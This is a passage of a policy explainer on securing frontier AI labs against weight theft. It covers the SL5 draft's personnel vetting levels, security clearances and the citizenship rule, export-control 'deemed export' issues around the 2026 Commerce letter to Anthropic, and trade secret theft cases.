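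The rule on cables is stricter than the government's, but letting a lab's chief security officer accredit its own data centers is the weakest part of the design. An officer who refused to accredit one could leave billions of dollars of chips idle and would have to justify that to their employer. Defense contractors had less incentive to pass themselves, and self-assessment still worked badly for them. They also risk a False Claims Act case if they lie, whereas a lab with no federal contract doesn't, because it submits no claims for payment to the government. Thiergart and colleagues list how much assurance self-accreditation provides as an open question.

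### SenL-5 and what private vetting loses

The draft sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for people who have custody of the weights. Everyone fills in the private questionnaire, and the top two levels also require interviews with the employee and with references. Employees at SenL-3 must report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. SenL-4 adds notice of travel, and SenL-5 adds restrictions that continue after the person leaves. The lab repeats the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest, and it monitors SenL-5 staff intensively when they use sensitive systems.

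A lab can start all this without a sponsor or a classified contract, so it avoids the main obstacle to getting clearances for its staff. But private vetting is weaker than a clearance in several ways.

A company can use only records that private employers may legally access. It cannot search the government's terrorism databases or enroll staff in the FBI service that reports new arrests to agencies. A planted employee with a clean public record might pass the screening. State privacy laws could also restrict the checks a company can run. Thiergart and colleagues name California, where several leading labs are based, and Illinois as places where monitoring may be difficult.

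The threat of prison is weaker too. Knowingly lying on the government's SF-86 is a federal crime, while an employee who lies on a private form mostly risks losing the job. Stealing weights would still be a crime under federal trade secret law, which punishes theft more severely if the thief means to help a foreign government. But trade secret law generally does not cover gross negligence or leaks by people who wanted no commercial gain, while the laws on defense secrets cover some cases of both. A researcher who gives away a training method through careless talk would probably face a lawsuit at worst.

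The employer also takes over the adjudicator's role. A government adjudicator loses nothing by rejecting a brilliant engineer, but a lab might lose months of work. The lab therefore has a reason to resolve doubts in the engineer's favor, whereas government guidelines require resolving them against the engineer.

The entry rule also creates a practical problem. All workstations on the separate network are in Red Zones, and only SenL-5 staff can enter those without an escort. If 300 researchers needed the network and only 20 people held the top grade, each of the 20 would have to escort an average of 14 others. A lab could avoid this by giving the grade to nearly everyone, but SenL-5 would no longer identify the few people trusted with the weights.

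The March draft described government involvement as something labs "may need to pursue". In June, the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* made it the first of two paths. Under a formal partnership, government investigators and adjudicators would vet employees, which the task force considers the strongest assurance, though it might require a new law. The second path, the SenL grades, is for labs without such a partnership. The revision is sensible because the standard assumes attackers who could spend years recruiting or placing one employee.

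### Reactions, cost and adoption

Security staff from the labs helped write the draft. The acknowledgments name OpenAI's chief information security officer, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency, among others. Their help does not commit their employers to anything and, according to the acknowledgments, does not necessarily mean they endorse the contents.

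Few reactions to the draft have been published. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an assessment from the wider field. It sets out an agenda based on the views of more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society. It does not evaluate the draft, but several of its priorities match the draft's weak points. Participants ranked protection of weights inside the chip fourth in importance, partnerships between government and labs sixth, and methods for auditing AI companies seventh. Their first choice was a national strategy to deter states from theft and sabotage, which no lab can provide. The agenda is not fully independent evidence, since at least three people who co-wrote it also contributed to the SL5 draft, and two of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security assessments to labs.

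Gekker and colleagues also call for public money for measures that a company cannot justify commercially. Funding these measures would require a rough cost estimate, which the draft does not include. Nevo's figure of tens of billions of dollars was for entire secure data centers, so it does not show how much SL5 would add to the cost of one that a lab already planned to build. Lost research time could matter more than construction costs, and nobody has published an estimate of that either. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a Substack post, describes lab security teams as trying to improve protection without slowing development.

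By early December 2026, no frontier lab had publicly said it had adopted any part of the standard. The closest step is a set of mock SL5 data centers, which Thiergart's team is building as prototypes "in coordination with frontier AI labs", according to *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile from the research training program MATS. The profile does not name the labs. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that hosted the project, predicts that on the current path labs will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

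The Pentagon could give parts of the draft legal force by writing them into the contract rule under section 1513. The two are fairly compatible because both draw on NIST's SP 800 series and call for much stronger protection than CMMC. Officials would then have to decide whether to let a lab's own security chief accredit the site or to find government inspectors to do it.

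## Foreign researchers and the citizenship rule

Only US citizens can hold a security clearance, a rule that ClearanceJobs' *Security clearances for non-U.S. citizens* traces to Executive Order 12968. If a frontier lab required clearances for all its research, it would have to move every foreign national to other work, including green card holders who have lived in the United States for decades. The government can make exceptions for individual foreign experts, but these are too narrow for a lab that employs hundreds of such experts.

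### Limited access authorizations

The exception is called a limited access authorization. Under the NISPOM, as published in the Code of Federal Regulations, DCSA can grant one in "rare circumstances" to a foreigner with unusual skills urgently needed for a specific government contract, if no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. The authorization covers information up to the Secret level for one project, and DCSA cancels it when the project ends.

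Suppose the imagined lab that is adapting a model to the Navy's Secret sonar recordings wants help from a Canadian researcher who designed the model. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* sets out the steps:

1. The lab gets a written decision from a government disclosure official that the information can go to a Canadian, or an export license from the State Department.
2. The Navy official responsible for the program endorses the application.
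3. The lab gives DCSA an approved technology control plan, which describes how it will keep her away from everything else.
4. Once DCSA approves the application, she fills in the SF-86 and undergoes the investigation used for Top Secret clearances, although she may see nothing above Secret.

She could not start early on an interim basis, as citizens often can. Even with the authorization, she could not see intelligence, nuclear weapons data or information about securing government communications. According to the law firm Tully Legal, the employer must justify the authorization again at least once a year, and the employee cannot appeal if the government revokes it over her eligibility.

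A Chinese colleague would have almost no chance, because officials must first decide that the information can be released to the employee's own country.

No public count of these authorizations is readily available, but the conditions suggest they are rare. The NISPOM also tells contractors to make every effort to keep foreigners out of jobs that may require classified access. A lab could plausibly argue that one Canadian researcher is irreplaceable, but not that 300 foreign researchers are.

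### Citizens with foreign ties

A foreign-born researcher who becomes a US citizen can apply for a clearance like any other citizen. Having a second passport or relatives abroad does not necessarily disqualify the applicant.

The country a person has ties to still matters. An American born in China whose parents live in Shanghai would have a harder time getting a clearance than the Brazilian-born engineer described earlier, because China has a record of spying on the United States. Requiring clearances would therefore exclude some citizens as well as almost all foreigners.

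### How many researchers the rule would exclude

Frontier labs do not publish the share of their staff who are foreign nationals, so it is unknown. The best available figure covers a different group, leading AI researchers based in the United States. *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, an article in the online law and policy journal Just Security, cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of these researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023.

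The citizenship rule would exclude fewer than 70 percent of leading researchers. That figure includes immigrants who have become citizens and could include Americans who studied abroad, and it covers researchers who do not work at frontier labs. The rule would exclude 35 percent of leading researchers if half of that 70 percent were citizens, and 14 percent if four-fifths were.

The article also cites MacroPolo's talent tracker, in which 38 percent of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. That figure shows where people studied, not their citizenship, and is not specific to American labs.

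A lab could suffer badly from losing even 14 percent of its researchers if they included the people who designed its training methods.

### The June 2026 memorandum and letter

In June 2026 the government offered to help labs vet their staff. A week later it cut off one lab's foreign employees from the lab's best models.

The White House made the offer in *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5. It gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days, until early October, to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to secure the most advanced AI. The help "may include" personnel vetting, threat intelligence, joint break-in exercises and technical support like that given to defense contractors. The memorandum also directed agencies to use special pay to hire AI experts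 and to start building a reserve of outside experts.

The memorandum neither required labs to vet anyone nor guaranteed that agencies would do it for them. It also gave investigators none of the new legal authority that Mitch and colleagues thought such checks would need.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department about its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company now needed a license to give any foreign national access to them, inside or outside the United States. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned off both models for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order also covered the company's own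 foreign employees.

The government had not accused those employees of anything. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaks and that, according to the administration, Anthropic failed to respond seriously. A senior official blamed the export controls on the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied that the jailbreak it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak.

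Nationality mattered because the government had chosen export controls, which apply to foreigners. It had little to do with the stated danger, since a jailbreak works as well for an American as for a foreigner. The employees seem to have lost access as a side effect.

On June 26, Commerce dropped the license requirement on Mythos 5 for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees. On June 30, it lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic's foreign staff had therefore lost access to Mythos for at least two weeks and to Fable for about 18 days.

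Other labs have reason to worry about a similar order. Just Security, citing the news site The Information, reports that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at all American labs from frontier models. They left the idea out of the June 2 executive order after companies objected.

### Why showing technology to a foreigner counts as an export

The letter relied on the "deemed export" rule, an old part of American export law. If a chip company in Texas shows a controlled manufacturing process to an Indian engineer on its staff, the law treats this as an export to India, and the company may need a license. The rule, quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, applies to "any release in the United States" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. The release counts as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent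 residency.

Export law does not count permanent residents of the United States as foreign persons, so an engineer with a green card can work with export-controlled technology. The same engineer cannot get a security clearance, which requires citizenship.

The government usually controls a technology by adding it to a public list. A Biden administration rule would have created an entry for model weights, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Commerce instead sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement on one company immediately, without public comment, as Lawfare explains.

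The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on military intelligence. Harvard Law Review considers it an odd choice because it concerns users from a limited set of countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered all foreigners.

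It is also unclear whether using a model counts as a release of its technology. A person who asks Claude a question sees the answer, not the weights or the source code. Commerce wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. Those who consider use a release could reply that AI is different because users can copy a model's abilities through distillation. This reply is weak, according to the Harvard Law Review, because the deemed export rule excludes the machine-readable form of ordinary software, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough effort.

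In its view, access to the weights is probably a release. The legal argument is therefore strongest for the few employees who work with the weights directly, and weakest for customers and for staff who only query a model.

Congress and the courts had little time to test the argument. On June 18 the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) published a letter asking whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 law. A company sued over the controls on June 23, and Commerce withdrew them a week later. In July the department's export control chief, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026).

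Export law can affect a lab's foreign staff even without such a letter, because a model's answer may contain controlled information. Just Security gives the example of testing whether an unreleased model can help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If a French employee runs the test and the model produces controlled technical data, the lab may have exported that data to France, which it cannot always foresee.

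### Theft by foreigners and by citizens

The best-known AI theft by a foreign employee happened at Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese national hired in 2019, took more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents between May 2022 and April 2023. Prosecutors said he uploaded them to his personal cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The documents covered Google's AI chips and supercomputing systems, not model weights.

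In 2023 Ding founded a company in China that proposed to train large AI models. He also applied to a Chinese government talent program and wrote that he planned to help China reach the international level in computing infrastructure, according to the Justice Department.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage (Bloomberg Government, *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*, 2026). The judge later set aside the espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government during the relevant period, according to Business Today (2026). On September 1 the judge sentenced him to a year minus one day in prison for the trade secret thefts (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026).

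The Ding case shows that a foreign employee can take valuable AI secrets from a leading company over many months. A citizens-only rule would have prevented the theft, but an ordinary background check in 2019 could not have found a company that Ding founded four years later. Google would have had a better chance of stopping him with limits on uploads to personal accounts and regular checks on employees' outside businesses. These measures also work against disloyal citizens.

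Chenguang Gong, a citizen of both the United States and China, pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft and was sentenced to 46 months, longer than Ding's sentence. He had transferred more than 3,600 files from the Los Angeles-area company where he worked, including trade secrets about detecting nuclear missile launches and tracking hypersonic missiles. He was not convicted of espionage either. The citizenship rule would not have kept him from applying for a clearance. Snowden and Teixeira were also citizens, and both had clearances when they leaked.

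A few cases cannot show whether foreign nationals are more likely to steal, because that requires knowing the theft rate per employee in each group, including undiscovered thefts. There is still good reason to look at foreign ties, because a foreign government can threaten an employee's family or offer the employee a career back home. But citizenship is a crude measure of those ties. Many American citizens have close relatives in China, and many foreign researchers come from allied countries and have no connection to China.

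Exclusion could also help the countries it is meant to guard against. China already recruits foreign-trained researchers through programs such as Qiming, and Just Security warns that a hostile policy would push more of them abroad. An employee on a work visa who loses a job at an American lab may have to leave the country, and would take with them any training methods they remember. The United States made this mistake with Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California. He lost his clearance in 1950 over alleged communist ties, left for China in 1955, and led the development of its missiles.

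This argument is strongest for people who already know a lab's secrets. It is weaker for new hires, because they have no secrets to take home yet and would learn more every year they stayed.

### What a lab may not do on its own

A lab that hired only citizens would probably break the law unless the government required it to. The Immigration and Nationality Act prohibits most employers from rejecting or firing citizens, refugees, people granted asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status. This protection doesn't cover people on temporary work visas. The Act allows such discrimination if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it.

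The imagined lab could therefore reserve jobs on the Navy's classified project for people who can get clearances, but it could not use that contract to justify rejecting a refugee for a commercial research job. Export controls would not justify the rejection either, since they treat refugees and permanent residents much like citizens.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 also gives visa holders some protection. It prohibits discrimination based on national origin, which could make it risky for a lab to single out employees born in China, whatever their citizenship.

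If the Pentagon's contract rule under section 1513 required citizens for certain jobs, the lab could follow it without breaking the ban on citizenship discrimination. But the Pentagon would have to decide which jobs were sensitive enough to justify losing the foreigners who do them.

### Vetting foreigners without excluding them

Just Security proposes a middle course based on technology control plans, which chip companies, defense contractors and universities have used for decades to employ foreigners around controlled technology. The amount of vetting would depend on how much harm an employee could do.

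| Employee's access | Vetting |
|---|---|
| Ordinary work, with no need for controlled information | A check of immigration status and government watchlists |
| Unreleased models, or tests of a model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks | A deeper review of travel, contacts and business ties abroad |
| The ability to move weights or turn off a model's safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, criteria adapted from the clearance guidelines, and continuous vetting |

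Arms export rules already use the kind of review in the middle row. Under these rules, nationality alone does not decide whether a foreign employee may receive military technical data. Some transfers are allowed if the employer checks for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel or continuing business there.

The lab would also record employees' prompts to its internal models and the models' outputs. Logging who opened a file can protect a secret at an ordinary company, but it would not be enough at the lab because a model can produce controlled information that was never in a file.

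A lab would still need a separate license for each Chinese citizen whose work involved controlled technology, because no license exception covers them. It would have to keep that person away from the work while the application was pending. For military technical data, the government's policy is to deny the license. Just Security suggests keeping Chinese employees out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model, instead of barring them from the model. That would harm a lab much less than excluding them from its research.

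California law makes private vetting difficult. A lab there that hires an outside firm to investigate an applicant must describe the inquiry to the applicant, get their permission and let them request a copy of the report. If the firm learns that an applicant's brother works for a foreign intelligence service, the report could reveal how much the investigators know, and the applicant could pass it on to the brother.

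The government could carry out the June memorandum by keeping such evidence to itself and sending the lab only a recommendation. But a rejected researcher might then never learn why. Because government databases contain errors, foreign employees should get something like the written reasons and hearing that clearance applicants get.

Mitch and colleagues suggest an even simpler system, in which a lab submits the names of people who need sensitive access and an agency returns a pass or a fail. The agency would look for ties to foreign intelligence services, terrorism or serious crime. The government has run similar programs for other private workers:

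- Port workers need a Transportation Worker Identification Credential, which requires checks of identity, criminal history and terrorism links.
- Chemical plants once had to screen employees and visitors against the terrorism watchlist. The screening identified at least ten people with suspected links to terrorism.

These programs show that the government can screen private employees on a large scale without giving them clearances. They are weaker evidence that it could find spies at AI labs. A terrorist may already be on a watchlist, while an intelligence service would choose a recruit with a clean record. Mitch and colleagues also warn that such checks can flag innocent people and miss employees who are careless or need money.

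Labs can reduce vetting by giving fewer people sensitive access. RAND's limits for SL3 would let only 20 people copy the weights. In a lab with 2,000 researchers, that is 1 percent, so even a strict citizenship requirement for those jobs would let most foreign staff stay in their current jobs. The SL5 Task Force's private SenL-5 grade follows the same principle but does not require a clearance.

A lab that also wanted to protect its training methods, which far more people need to know, would have to vet much of its staff, including foreigners, or split its researchers into small groups that know little about each other's work.
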